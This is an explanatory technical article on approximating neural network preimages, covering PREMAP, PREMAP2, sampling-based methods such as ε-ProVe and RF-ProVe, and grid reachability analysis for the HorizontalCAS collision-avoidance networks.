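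Trying every input is practical for a controller with eight inputs, but not for an image with 784 pixels. Each trial requires its own bounds, and running hundreds of trials in parallel can exceed a GPU's memory. PREMAP therefore uses ReLU splitting for images. Its original rule picks the neuron that is on for closest to half of the sampled points.

### When a neuron's boundary bends

Linear inequalities can describe a split on a neuron in the first hidden layer, but not the bent boundary of a deeper neuron. Zhang and colleagues replace the bent boundary with a flat one, and state that any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds can define the flat one.

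This keeps the polytopes separate but doesn't guarantee that they lie inside the preimage. Suppose A's lead is 0.5 − max(0, h), where h is the input to a deep neuron. When the neuron is off, the lead is 0.5, so A wins on the whole off side. If the flat boundary places a point with h = 0.8 on that side, the polytope includes it, although A's lead there is −0.3.

The guarantee holds if the off side contains only points where the upper bound on h is at most 0, and the on side only points where the lower bound is at least 0. This leaves out points between the two boundaries, so the set loses some coverage. Another option is to define each side by the neuron's actual sign, but checking whether an input belongs to the set then requires running the network as well as testing the linear inequalities, and the pieces may no longer be polytopes.

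### Using the split throughout the network

A ReLU split also restricts which inputs are possible, and this can tighten the bounds on other neurons. To avoid solving a linear program for every neuron, PREMAP uses a multiplier β ≥ 0, as INVPROP does for output constraints. On the side of the split where h ≤ 0, it adds βh to the lead. Since βh is never positive there, any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the lead. Where h ≥ 0, PREMAP subtracts βh instead.

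For example, let an earlier neuron output a = max(0, x), where x runs from −1 to 1, and let a later neuron receive h = a − 0.5. Suppose that A's lead is 0.6 − a when the later neuron is off. The triangle gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, so without a multiplier the lead is at least 0.1 − x/2, which proves that A wins for x ≤ 0.2. With β = 1, the expression becomes

0.6 − a + (a − 0.5) = 0.1.

The uncertain quantity a cancels out. The bound now proves that A wins wherever the later neuron is off, that is, for every x up to 0.5.

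PREMAP tunes the multiplier β together with the slopes by gradient ascent on the smooth score. β can't help in the two-neuron example network, because the inputs to the neurons are already exact linear functions of x₁ and x₂. It helps only when it cancels relaxation errors from earlier layers.

### Stopping early

PREMAP can stop at any time and still return a valid answer, because every polytope it computes lies inside the preimage. A longer run covers more of the preimage by replacing some polytopes with better ones. If PREMAP stopped after the first split in the small network, its answer would cover 90% of A's preimage and contain no input that the network classifies as B.

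Zhang and colleagues also prove that a split never reduces the total volume covered. In a smaller region, the neurons have narrower ranges, so the lines fit more closely and the new polytopes together contain everything that the old one did. The proof does not account for the gradient search, which could settle on worse slopes after a split. A program could avoid this loss by keeping the old polytope whenever the new ones cover less.

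ReLU splitting eventually gives an exact answer, because once PREMAP has fixed every unstable neuron as on or off, no relaxation remains and the bounds equal the leads. This could take exponentially many splits for a large network, so users normally set a target coverage and a limit on time or splits. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* notes that no theorem predicts how many splits a target will need, so PREMAP has to estimate its coverage by sampling as it runs.

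### Why the inside is usually harder than the outside

Class B shows how an under-approximation can fail where an over-approximation succeeds. B's lead is 1 − z₁ − z₂, so a lower bound on it needs upper bounds on the neurons. Over the whole square, the triangles give z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so B provably wins only where x₁ ≤ −1, which is the left edge of the square and has no area. The upper lines are fixed, so there are no slopes to tune.

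The over-approximation uses the lower lines instead. With both slopes at 1, it rules B out wherever x₁ > 0.5, which leaves an area of 3. B's preimage has an area of 2.75, so the approximation ratio is 1.09 before any splitting. The under-approximation covers 0% of the preimage before splitting, 48% after a split on the first neuron and 100% after splits on both.

For class A, the under-approximation starts better, at 80%, while the over-approximation is the whole square, with a ratio of 3.2. Neither type is harder for every class, but if an over-approximation's linear bounds remove nothing, it can fall back on the walls of the region, which may already fit the preimage well. An under-approximation has no such fallback, because an inequality that is too strict can leave it empty.

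The fallback matters most when the class fills nearly all of the domain. Small changes to an image rarely change its label, so the whole box of altered images is often a close over-approximation of the correct class's preimage. If the preimage fills 95% of the box, the box has about 1.05 times the preimage's volume. An under-approximation still requires a proof that every input it includes gets the correct label.

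Zhang and colleagues' measurements on the VCAS networks fit this explanation. For the advisory whose under-approximation took 15 polytopes, a single polytope usually gave an over-approximation with a ratio of about 1.04 in one second. But for another advisory, the over-approximation on one of the networks needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

### PREMAP on controllers

Zhang and colleagues tested input splitting on three simulated control tasks. Cartpole is the pole-balancing task. In Lunarlander, a network lands a spacecraft. In Dubinsrejoin, it steers an aircraft into position beside a leader. Their networks have 128, 128 and 512 hidden neurons, and four, eight and eight inputs. The target was 75% coverage of the inputs that lead to one chosen action:

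| Task | Range of the varied input | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | −2 to −1 | 25 | 13 s |
| Cartpole | −2 to 0 | 66 | 31 s |
| Lunarlander | −1 to 0 | 18 | 14 s |
| Lunarlander | −4 to 0 | 97 | 76 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 183 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 590 s |

PREMAP reached the target every time, and the computation required grew roughly in proportion to the size of the domain. Higher targets can require much more computation. For Cartpole, where the chosen action has only one alternative, the number of polytopes rose roughly in line with the target, but for Dubinsrejoin it rose steeply as the target approached 100%. The Dubinsrejoin network makes two choices at once, each from four options, so six leads must all be positive.

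Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with the newer version of INVPROP in auto_LiRPA, which can produce both types of approximation. On Lunarlander, both tools covered about 76% of the preimage, but PREMAP needed 8 seconds and 12 polytopes, while INVPROP needed 325 seconds and 256. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds, while INVPROP had covered only 44% after six minutes. PREMAP's better choice of splits outweighed INVPROP's tighter neuron bounds. The two ideas are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining them.

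On smaller domains, input splitting needed far fewer polytopes than ReLU splitting for Cartpole (3 against 106), Lunarlander (36 against 134) and Dubinsrejoin (2 against 226). One cut through the input box can stabilise many neurons at once, whereas a ReLU split is certain to stabilise only one. But each input cut takes longer to choose, and on Lunarlander input splitting took 35 seconds, compared with 14 for ReLU splitting.

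### PREMAP on handwritten digits

For images, Zhang and colleagues used a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They allowed every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, and looked for the altered images that the network still classifies correctly. They again set a target of 75%, this time with ReLU splitting.

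| Largest change per pixel | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100% (2 polytopes, 3 s) | 100% (2 polytopes, 3 s) |
| 0.07 | 75% (247 polytopes, 131 s) | 76% (40 polytopes, 29 s) |
| 0.08 | 75% (522 polytopes, 306 s) | 75% (290 polytopes, 218 s) |
| 0.09 | 17% (733 polytopes, 507 s) | 75% (563 polytopes, 366 s) |

The sharp rise after 0.06 is less surprising in 784 dimensions than it would be in two, because increasing the limit from 0.06 to 0.07 makes the volume of the box (7/6)⁷⁸⁴ times as large, a factor of more than 10⁵². The multipliers helped most on the largest box, where PREMAP missed the target without them.

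In a second test, a small patch of pixels could take any values while the rest of the image stayed fixed. With multipliers, one polytope covered the whole preimage for a 3 by 3 pixel patch in the centre. For a 4 by 4 patch, PREMAP covered only 43% after 678 polytopes. In a corner, seven polytopes covered 86% for a 7 by 7 patch, but 954 polytopes covered only 21% for an 8 by 7 patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels affect more neurons, which leaves more of them unstable.

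Over-approximations worked for much larger patches. PREMAP reached a ratio of 1.25 for patches of 11 by 11 in the centre and 16 by 16 in a corner. For a patch of 10 by 10 in the centre, the whole box already met that target, so Zhang and colleagues lowered the target to 1.1 for that patch. The multipliers had almost no effect on over-approximations, because the search left them close to 0.

PREMAP also produced a useful result in a case that the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't decide. With changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered the entire box, according to a sampling estimate. This is strong evidence that nearly all the altered images keep their label, but it doesn't prove that all of them do, because a few misclassified images could occupy too little volume for any sample to hit.

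### What PREMAP2 changed

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which keeps PREMAP's overall procedure but makes ReLU splitting much faster. PREMAP2 also handles convolutional networks, which have far more neurons to split than fully connected networks of similar size.

**Choosing neurons by their error.** PREMAP2 estimates how much error each neuron's relaxation adds, because an even split of the samples is a poor guide to how much the bounds will improve. A neuron could be on for exactly half of the samples and have almost no influence on the scores. When a neuron is off, its true output is 0 but the lower line gives αh, which is negative unless α is 0. PREMAP2 measures this error at the lowest possible h, as an area over all negative h, and as an average over the samples where the neuron is off,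 and weights each measure by the neuron's influence on the leads. A fourth measure is the height of the triangle at h = 0, which is −lu/(u − l) for a neuron whose input runs from l to u.

Björklund and colleagues tried many random combinations of ten rules and fitted a statistical model to the results. Combinations of three to five rules did best, and the combination of these four measures ranked first. Using PREMAP's original rule was associated with slower progress.

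**Drawing fresh samples.** The original PREMAP draws all its samples at the start, and every ReLU split divides them between the two sides. Ten even splits leave about ten of 10,000 samples in each region. With so few, the volume estimates are unreliable and the slopes may suit only those points. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a region has too few.

At first the program samples from the whole domain and keeps the points that fall in the region. When this wastes too many samples, it switches to hit-and-run sampling. Starting from a point inside a polytope, it picks a random direction, finds the two places where the line through the point in that direction leaves the polytope, and moves to a random point between them. Repeating this eventually spreads the points evenly through the polytope. Consecutive points lie close together, so the program takes several steps between the ones it keeps.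 The polytope may be slightly larger than the region, so the program also discards points where a split neuron has the wrong sign.

**Passing bounds backwards.** A split can narrow the ranges of the inputs and of neurons in earlier layers. In the small network, take the box with x₁ in [−1, 0.2] and x₂ in [0, 0.7], and split on the first neuron. On the side where h₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ must be at least −0.7. The range of h₂ = x₁ − x₂ then narrows from [−1.7, 0.2] to [−1.4, 0.2], which shrinks its triangle. PREMAP2 applies this arithmetic to every earlier layer and then updates the later layers.

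Optimising the slopes and multipliers is slow, so PREMAP2 avoids it where it can. An under-approximation can leave out a region if none of its samples belong to the preimage, and an over-approximation can include the whole region if all of them do. PREMAP2 also looks for unstable neurons that are on for every sample, or off for every sample, and splits on all of them at once. The side without samples is either unreachable or very small. An under-approximation can safely drop it, but an over-approximation has to keep it unless the bounds prove it is empty.

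Björklund and colleagues tested three of these changes on image classifiers by switching them off. The new way of choosing neurons helped most, and the shortcuts also helped considerably. Passing bounds backwards made little difference because the extra computation took up much of the time it saved, especially in convolutional networks. They suggest turning it off for larger networks. They did not test the new sampling method separately.

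### The control tasks again

Björklund and colleagues ran both PREMAP and PREMAP2 with ReLU splitting on the same three control tasks, with a ten-minute limit. The target was again 75%, and the results are averages over ten runs. The second column shows Zhang and colleagues' earlier results on the same domains with input splitting.

| Task | PREMAP, input splitting | PREMAP, ReLU splitting | PREMAP2, ReLU splitting |
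|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76% in 31 s | 27% after 600 s | 78% in 21 s |
| Lunarlander | 75% in 48 s | 49% after 600 s | 75% in 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75% in 183 s | 0% after 600 s | 47% after 596 s |

With ReLU splitting, PREMAP2 clearly outperformed PREMAP. On Cartpole, it reached the target in about 16 splitting steps, while PREMAP had not reached it after more than 4,600. Over-approximations were easier for both versions, and both reached a ratio of 1.25 on every task. PREMAP2 was still faster, most of all on Dubinsrejoin, where it took 2 seconds and PREMAP took 221.

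The comparison understates the original PREMAP's performance on these tasks because it runs the tool with ReLU splitting, which works poorly here. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that input splitting may work better for Cartpole and Dubinsrejoin. On Dubinsrejoin, the original PREMAP with input splitting reached the target in about three minutes, while PREMAP2 with ReLU splitting was still well short of it after ten. The times come from different experiments, possibly on different hardware, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The type of split can matter more than the version of the tool for a controller with eight inputs.

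## Measuring the preimage by volume and by sampling

An ordinary verifier checks whether a network gives the required output everywhere in a region. A quantitative property is less demanding. Zhang and colleagues define it by an input region I, a set of required outputs O and a share p, and it holds if

vol(f⁻¹(O)) / vol(I) ≥ p,

where the preimage f⁻¹(O) includes only inputs in I. In other words, at least a share p of the region has an output in O. This is useful when a network fails the ordinary check, because a network that is right on 99% of a region is very different from one that is right on 40%.

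### Proving that the share is large enough

Only an under-approximation can prove a minimum share, because its volume can't exceed the preimage's. An over-approximation may include any number of points outside the preimage.

The first under-approximating polytope for A, x₁ ≥ 0.5, has an area of 1 out of 4, which proves that A wins on at least 25% of the square. Proving "at least 30%" requires a total area of 1.2. Splitting on the first neuron raises the area to only 1.125, but splitting on the second raises it to 1.25, which is enough. After the second split, the polytopes equal the preimage, so A wins on exactly 31.25% of the square and the claim "at least 35%" is false.

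PREMAP's verification procedure likewise refines the under-approximation and returns "true" as soon as the volume reaches the required share. If it has split every unstable neuron and the volume is still too small, it returns "false". If it reaches its step limit first, it returns "unknown".

Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound with either type of split. With ReLU splitting, it is also complete for piecewise-linear networks if the user sets no limit on the number of steps. Input splitting does not guarantee completeness, because box-shaped cuts may never make every neuron stable.

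An over-approximation can refute a claimed minimum share, though it can't prove one. Before any splitting, the over-approximation of class B has an area of 3, so B wins on at most 75% of the square, and a claim that it wins on at least 80% must be false. PREMAP's procedure doesn't use this shortcut, so it has to finish splitting before it can reject a claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on three controllers, with p = 0.9 and a region where the right action is known:

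| Situation | Required output | Polytopes | Time | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft climbs while an intruder below it descends | "Clear of conflict" | 6 | 5.6 s | 90.8% |
| Pole tilts right while its cart moves right | Push left | 11 | 12.1 s | 90.0% |
| Spacecraft falls quickly towards its landing pad | Fire main engine | 120 | 429.5 s | 90.0% |

### What PREMAP proves and what it estimates

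PREMAP proves that the points in its polytopes have the required output, but it usually estimates the polytopes' volume by sampling, because computing the exact volume is slow when there are many inputs. However, the soundness proof assumes exact volumes.

The difference matters when a result barely reaches its target, as in the last two rows of the table. With 10,000 random points, an estimate near 90% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 89.7%. The claim "at least 90%" would then be false, though the polytopes would still be correct. To avoid this, a user could keep refining until the estimate is safely above the target, or compute the exact volume of the final polytopes once.

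Coverage is the share of the preimage that the polytopes fill. It is harder to establish than a share of the region because the exact volume of the preimage is usually unknown. Coverage figures for large networks are therefore estimates, even when every polytope is proved correct.

### Confidence intervals

Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals to PREMAP2 to show how uncertain its volume estimates are. After several ReLU splits, the program estimates a region's volume by multiplying one fraction per split, and each fraction has its own sampling error. If 60% of the samples fall on one side of the first split, and 50% of the samples there fall on one side of the second, the resulting region fills about 30% of the domain.

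PREMAP2 estimates the combined error by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of points from the existing samples, with replacement, and recalculates the volumes. It repeats this many times, such as 1,000, and takes the middle 90% of the results as a 90% confidence interval. Both sides of a split have to use the same redrawn points, because a larger share on one side means a smaller share on the other.

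In tests on images with altered patches, most of these intervals were less than 1% wide with 2,000 samples per region. They were probably this narrow partly because most alterations leave the label unchanged, so the shares are close to 100%, where sampling is most precise. With 2,000 ordinary random samples, a 90% interval is about 0.7 percentage points wide for a share of 99% but 3.7 points wide for a share of 50%.

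Bootstrapping also can't detect errors that the samples missed. If all 2,000 samples have the right label, every redrawn set does too, and the interval has zero width. But if 0.15% of a region had wrong labels, all 2,000 samples would still have the right label about 5% of the time. Björklund and colleagues checked that PREMAP2's ordinary estimates fell inside the intervals at least 90% of the time, but this check compares two estimates from the same kind of sampling and doesn't compare either with the true volume.

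### Inputs that are not equally likely

Measuring by volume assumes that all inputs in a region are equally likely, which is rarely true in practice. PREMAP2 therefore lets the user give each input a weight, and averages its samples using those weights. In the small network, suppose inputs with x₁ > 0 are three times as likely as the others. A's preimage lies entirely in that half, so its share rises from 31.25% to 3 × 1.25 / (3 × 2 + 1 × 2), or about 47%.

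Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few heavy samples can dominate it. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If half the samples have weight 3 and the other half have weight 1, n_eff is 80% of the actual number of samples. Björklund and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when n_eff is far below the actual number, for instance under 1% of it.

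They used weights to study patches on a dark photograph of a traffic sign. They allowed any pixel colour, since an attacker might use a lamp or a reflector, but gave less weight to patches with pixels brighter than anything else in the photograph. The effective sample size was at least 30% of the actual number of samples, so the weighted estimates were reasonably well supported.

### Bounding a probability without sampling

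A program can calculate the exact probability that an input falls in a region for some distributions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) does this by dividing the input domain into boxes. Boxes are convenient because many common distributions have a formula for the probability of a box.

Björklund and colleagues' algorithm, ProbSpec, uses linear relaxation to sort the boxes into three groups: those that provably have the required output everywhere, those that provably have it nowhere, and those that are undecided. The total probability of the first group is a lower bound on the probability of the required output, and one minus the total probability of the second group is an upper bound. The algorithm then splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable, which tightens the bounds.

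In the small network, cutting the square into four vertical strips of equal width is enough to bound A's share. A provably wins throughout the rightmost strip and B throughout the leftmost, so A's share is between 25% and 75%. If inputs with x₁ > 0 are three times as likely as the rest, the same strips give bounds of 37.5% and 87.5%. Both pairs of bounds are certain except for possible rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the algorithm doesn't control.

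FairSquare, the tool introduced in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes with a slower logic-based solver. Boetius and colleagues report that ProbSpec took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare could not finish in 15 minutes. On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu networks, ProbSpec took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool took 33 minutes.

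### A fairness test and its threshold

Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 with ProbSpec on two networks that predict whether a person has a high income. Neither network takes the person's sex as an input. They tested demographic parity, which compares how often a network predicts a high income for women and for men. The weights come from a probability model of the population.

The smaller network has three inputs and two hidden neurons, and the larger has five inputs and 15 hidden neurons. The table shows the average bounds on each group's rate of high-income predictions, and the differences and ratios calculated from those bounds.

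| Network and tool | Women | Men | Men minus women | Women divided by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, PREMAP2 | 0.584 | 0.695 | 0.111 | 0.840 |
| Smaller, ProbSpec | 0.564 to 0.574 | 0.678 to 0.688 | 0.104 to 0.124 | 0.820 to 0.847 |
| Larger, PREMAP2 | 0.511 to 0.532 | 0.669 to 0.685 | 0.137 to 0.174 | 0.746 to 0.795 |
| Larger, ProbSpec | 0.464 to 0.554 | 0.633 to 0.708 | 0.079 to 0.244 | 0.655 to 0.875 |

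PREMAP2 took about 35 seconds per group on the larger network, whereas ProbSpec reached its ten-minute limit with much wider bounds. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the smaller network stays within the parity threshold, which they give as a difference of 0.15. They also conclude from PREMAP2's results that the larger network always violates it.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from a limit of 0.15 on the difference, because PREMAP2's bounds for the larger network allow a difference as small as 0.137. But Boetius and colleagues, whose experiment this test extends, define demographic parity as a ratio. The disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's rate must be at least some number, commonly 0.8. With a minimum of 0.8, the smaller network passes and the larger one, whose ratio is at most 0.795, fails. If 0.15 is instead the most the ratio may fall short of 1, both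 networks fail, because their ratios are below 0.85.

Even with a threshold of 0.8, the evidence against the larger network is weak. The women's upper bound has to be below 0.8 × 0.669 = 0.535, and it averages 0.532 but varies by about 0.029 between runs. Large variations are expected because the effective sample size was only 4% to 7% of the actual sample size.

The smaller network shows the same sampling error. PREMAP2 split both of the network's neurons, so the polytopes were exact and only their measured probability was uncertain. But PREMAP2's averages of 0.584 and 0.695 lie outside the ranges that ProbSpec proved for the same groups. ProbSpec's inconclusive answer for the larger network is therefore safer than PREMAP2's verdict.

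### Accepting a box because its samples pass

PREMAP uses sampling to measure regions that it has already proved correct. Other methods also use sampling to decide which regions are correct, which gives statistical confidence instead of proof. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, ε-ProVe.

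ε-ProVe starts with the whole input domain as one box and runs the network on random points in it. If every point has the required output, it accepts the box as safe. If none does, it labels the box unsafe. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests each half, until the boxes reach a minimum size ε. It leaves out any box that is still mixed at that size.

The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share q of a box has the required output. One random point then passes with probability q, and n independent points all pass with probability qⁿ. A user who wants a share of at least R needs boxes with q < R to fail the test. Such a box passes with a probability below Rⁿ, so the user chooses n to make Rⁿ at most a small number δ:

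n ln R ≤ ln δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

The inequality reverses in the last step because ln R is negative. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 6.908 / 0.005013 ≈ 1,378.1, so 1,379 samples are enough. If they all pass, the user can say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box has the required output.

The formula does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs, which makes the approach attractive for large problems. Greater confidence also requires relatively few extra samples. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in ten billion raises the number only to 4,594. VeriFair, a sampling tool for fairness properties described in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), uses error parameters so small that they have essentially no effect on its answers. Reducing the tolerated share of wrong points requires far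 more samples. Lowering it from 0.5% to one in a million, with δ still at 0.001, takes 6.9 million samples per box.

Marzari and colleagues compared ε-ProVe with exact counting on two networks with two inputs. Exact counting took more than three hours for each network, while ε-ProVe took less than half a second. ε-ProVe found safe shares of 43.69% and 78.50%, within one percentage point of the exact values of 44.46% and 79.1%. For one ACAS Xu network, it returned 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, covering 97.47% of the domain. A plain sample of a million points took 0.6 seconds and put the safe share at 99.25%. Plain sampling is faster and is enough if the user only needs the share, but it doesn't produce a set of safe regions.

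### Boxes from randomised decision trees

Thousands of boxes are hard for an engineer to read. RF-ProVe, the method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, searches for fewer, larger ones. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records whether each output is the required one. It then trains many decision trees on random selections from these examples.

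A decision tree divides the inputs by a series of comparisons, such as "is x₁ above 0.5?", chosen to separate the passing examples from the failing ones. Each path through the tree has at most five comparisons, and the inputs that follow it form a box. RF-ProVe collects the boxes that contain only passing examples, draws fresh samples in each, and discards any box where a sample fails. It adds boxes from further trees until the estimated coverage reaches the target.

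Fresh samples can catch errors that the training examples miss. In the small network, a tree might produce the box x₁ ≥ 0.49 for class A because no training example revealed an error just left of 0.5. About 1% of this box belongs to B, so the chance that 1,379 fresh samples all pass is roughly one in a million. If the tree produces x₁ ≥ 0.499 instead, only 0.1% of the box belongs to B, and the box passes about a quarter of the time. Accepting that box doesn't violate the test's guarantee, because the error is below 0.5%.

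The researchers measured the benefit of this test by switching it off. On Dubinsrejoin, the share of wrong points rose from 0.3% to 3.4% and the number of boxes from 136 to 308. On Lunarlander, the error without the test was 3.5%. The test made little difference on Cartpole, where the error without it was only 0.39%.

With the test on, RF-ProVe did best on Dubinsrejoin, where the target was 90% coverage:

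| Method | Regions | Coverage | Wrong points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

PREMAP missed the target, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems before reaching it. RF-ProVe had a smaller advantage on Lunarlander, where it took 59 seconds to reach 75% coverage, compared with 85 for PREMAP and 12 for ε-ProVe. But it needed only 42 boxes, while ε-ProVe needed 440.

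### How far the statistical guarantee reaches

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. If RF-ProVe tests 136 boxes, the confidence that all of them are good enough falls to 0.999¹³⁶, or about 87%. The true number of tests is higher, because rejected boxes count too, and with 1,000 tests the confidence is 37%. Dividing δ by the number of tests corrects for this, but for 1,000 tests it raises the number of samples per box from 1,379 to 2,757. RF-ProVe's formula does not include this correction, but Marzari and colleagues include a similar one in ε-ProVe and use 3,500 samples per box.

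RF-ProVe also skips drawing fresh samples if a box already contains enough passing training examples. The calculation above doesn't cover this case, because it requires a box fixed before the samples were drawn, and the walls of this box were fitted to the training examples to exclude failing ones. With 1,379 required samples and 20,000 training examples, RF-ProVe can only skip this step for boxes that hold about 7% of the examples or more.

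Another gap is that *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* extends the 0.5% limit from single boxes to their union by adding up volumes as if the boxes didn't overlap, though boxes from different trees may. If ten boxes share almost all their volume, but each also has a sliver of wrong points amounting to 0.5% of its volume that lies in no other box, wrong points make up nearly 5% of the union. The measured error of 0.3% suggests that nothing like this happened in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

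The guarantee on coverage is much weaker than the one on errors. It assumes that the preimage is exactly a union of boxes, each at least k grid cells wide in every direction. Fitting such a box to the grid can lose up to one cell at each end, which leaves at least (k − 2)/k of its width. With N inputs, the guaranteed coverage is therefore

((k − 2)/k)ᴺ.

| Inputs | Guaranteed coverage for k = 10 |
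|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

To guarantee 90% coverage with eight inputs, every box would have to be at least 153 cells wide. Preimages with sloping sides, such as the triangles in the small network, don't satisfy the assumption.

The theorem also requires far more training examples than the experiments used. With a grid of 32 cells per input, it requires over 1.4 million examples for two inputs and about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for eight. Dubinsrejoin has eight inputs, so the theorem does not guarantee its 90% coverage, which was measured on 10,000 test samples. In practice, coverage stays much higher than the formula suggests. In tests on artificial data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe kept it above 75%, with errors below a looser limit of 5%.

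### When a 0.3% error is tolerable

An error of 0.3% does little harm if people use the boxes to understand a network. An engineer may want to know roughly where a controller fires the main engine, compare two versions of the controller, or decide where to collect more training data. For these purposes, 136 boxes with a few wrong points are more informative than 1,002 correct polytopes that cover less.

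An error rate of 0.3% is a serious problem if a system relies on the boxes while it operates. If a vehicle's controller makes ten decisions a second and its inputs are spread evenly over the boxes, it will make a wrong decision about every 33 seconds. Real inputs are not spread evenly, and the error rate doesn't show where the wrong points lie. They may lie together along a boundary where the vehicle spends much of its time, or in a corner that it never visits. An attacker who can choose the inputs needs to find only one wrong point.

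PREMAP's lower coverage is easier to handle in such a system than wrong points inside accepted boxes. When an input lies outside PREMAP's polytopes, the system can switch to a cautious backup controller, although some of these switches will be unnecessary. The system doesn't switch for a wrong point inside an accepted box, because it can't distinguish that point from the correct points around it. An engineer could reduce this risk by running an ordinary verifier on each of the 136 boxes and keeping only those it proves correct, but the boxes that contain errors would then need further splitting.

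## Preimages in collision avoidance and control

When a neural network controls a vehicle, each output affects the next input, so a correct output for one input is not enough to make the vehicle safe. If a network turns an aircraft left, the positions the network receives a second later depend on that turn. To prove that the aircraft never collides, engineers have to combine an analysis of the network with a model of how the aircraft moves.

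### Turning advisories as classes

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to turn when another aircraft comes near. It uses a large table that scores every advisory in millions of possible encounters. Certified aircraft hardware has little memory, so researchers have trained small neural networks to approximate such tables. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built a similar open-source system, HorizontalCAS, because parts of ACAS Xu were not public.

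A HorizontalCAS network has three inputs: the intruder's distance ahead, its distance to the side, and the angle between the two aircraft's headings. It classifies each encounter by scoring five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "strong left", "weak right" and "strong right". The preimage of "strong left" is the set of encounters in which the network advises a hard left turn.

The system has 40 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation (eight values). Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Together they take up 442 kilobytes, compared with 40.6 megabytes for the table, and they give the same advisory as the table 97.9% of the time. Because they differ from the table the other 2.1% of the time, evidence about the table's safety does not automatically apply to them.

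### Following encounters through a grid

Julian and Kochenderfer checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together:

1. Divide the input space into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells near the intruder. Use a verifier to find every advisory that each network can give somewhere in each cell.
2. Mark all cells as reachable 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation.
3. For each reachable cell and each advisory possible there, compute a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
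4. Mark every cell that the box touches as reachable at that time, and repeat from step 3.

Cells at the edge of the sensing range always count as reachable, since a new intruder could appear there. The analysis fails if the reachable cells include a near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation once vertical separation is gone. If the set of reachable cells stops changing first, the aircraft stay safe at all later times.

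The first step took 14.8 billion checks and 227 hours of processor time. The analysis then proved that the two aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. This proof made the strict assumptions that the intruder flies straight and slightly slower than the other aircraft, which turns at exactly the advised rate, or flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict". Allowing the turn rates to vary even slightly made a near collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then retrained the networks to warn more readily, and the proof succeeded with variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second.

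They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when the measured position could be wrong by 5%. Neither result shows that the networks are unsafe, because the reachable cells include states that the real aircraft might never enter.

### Why the grid is pessimistic

Some cells straddle a decision boundary, so the network gives one advisory in part of the cell and another in the rest. The grid analysis applies both advisories to the whole cell.

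Suppose the small network controls a point in the square, where A moves the point 0.5 to the left and B moves it 0.5 to the right. Take the cell where x₁ runs from 0 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1. The network outputs A in the upper right half of this cell, where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and B in the lower left half. A grid analysis moves the whole cell both ways and finds a reachable area of 0.5. But each half moves only one way, so the true area is 0.25. If (0.9, 0.9) were a collision, the grid analysis would raise a false alarm, because B could carry the point there only from (0.4, 0.9), where the network outputs A.

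Matoba and Fleuret divided the three inputs into an evenly spaced grid and measured the share of cells that straddle a boundary between advisories. The share was 5.1% with 40 divisions per axis and 1.0% with 200. They compared only the advisories at each cell's eight corners, so the true shares could be higher. Julian and Kochenderfer's grid was not evenly spaced, so these percentages do not apply to it directly.

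Refining the grid only slowly reduces the share of cells that straddle a decision boundary. The boundaries are surfaces, so the number of cells they cross grows with the square of the number of divisions per axis, while the total number of cells grows with the cube. Going from 40 to 200 divisions per axis cuts the share to a fifth but takes 125 times as many cells.

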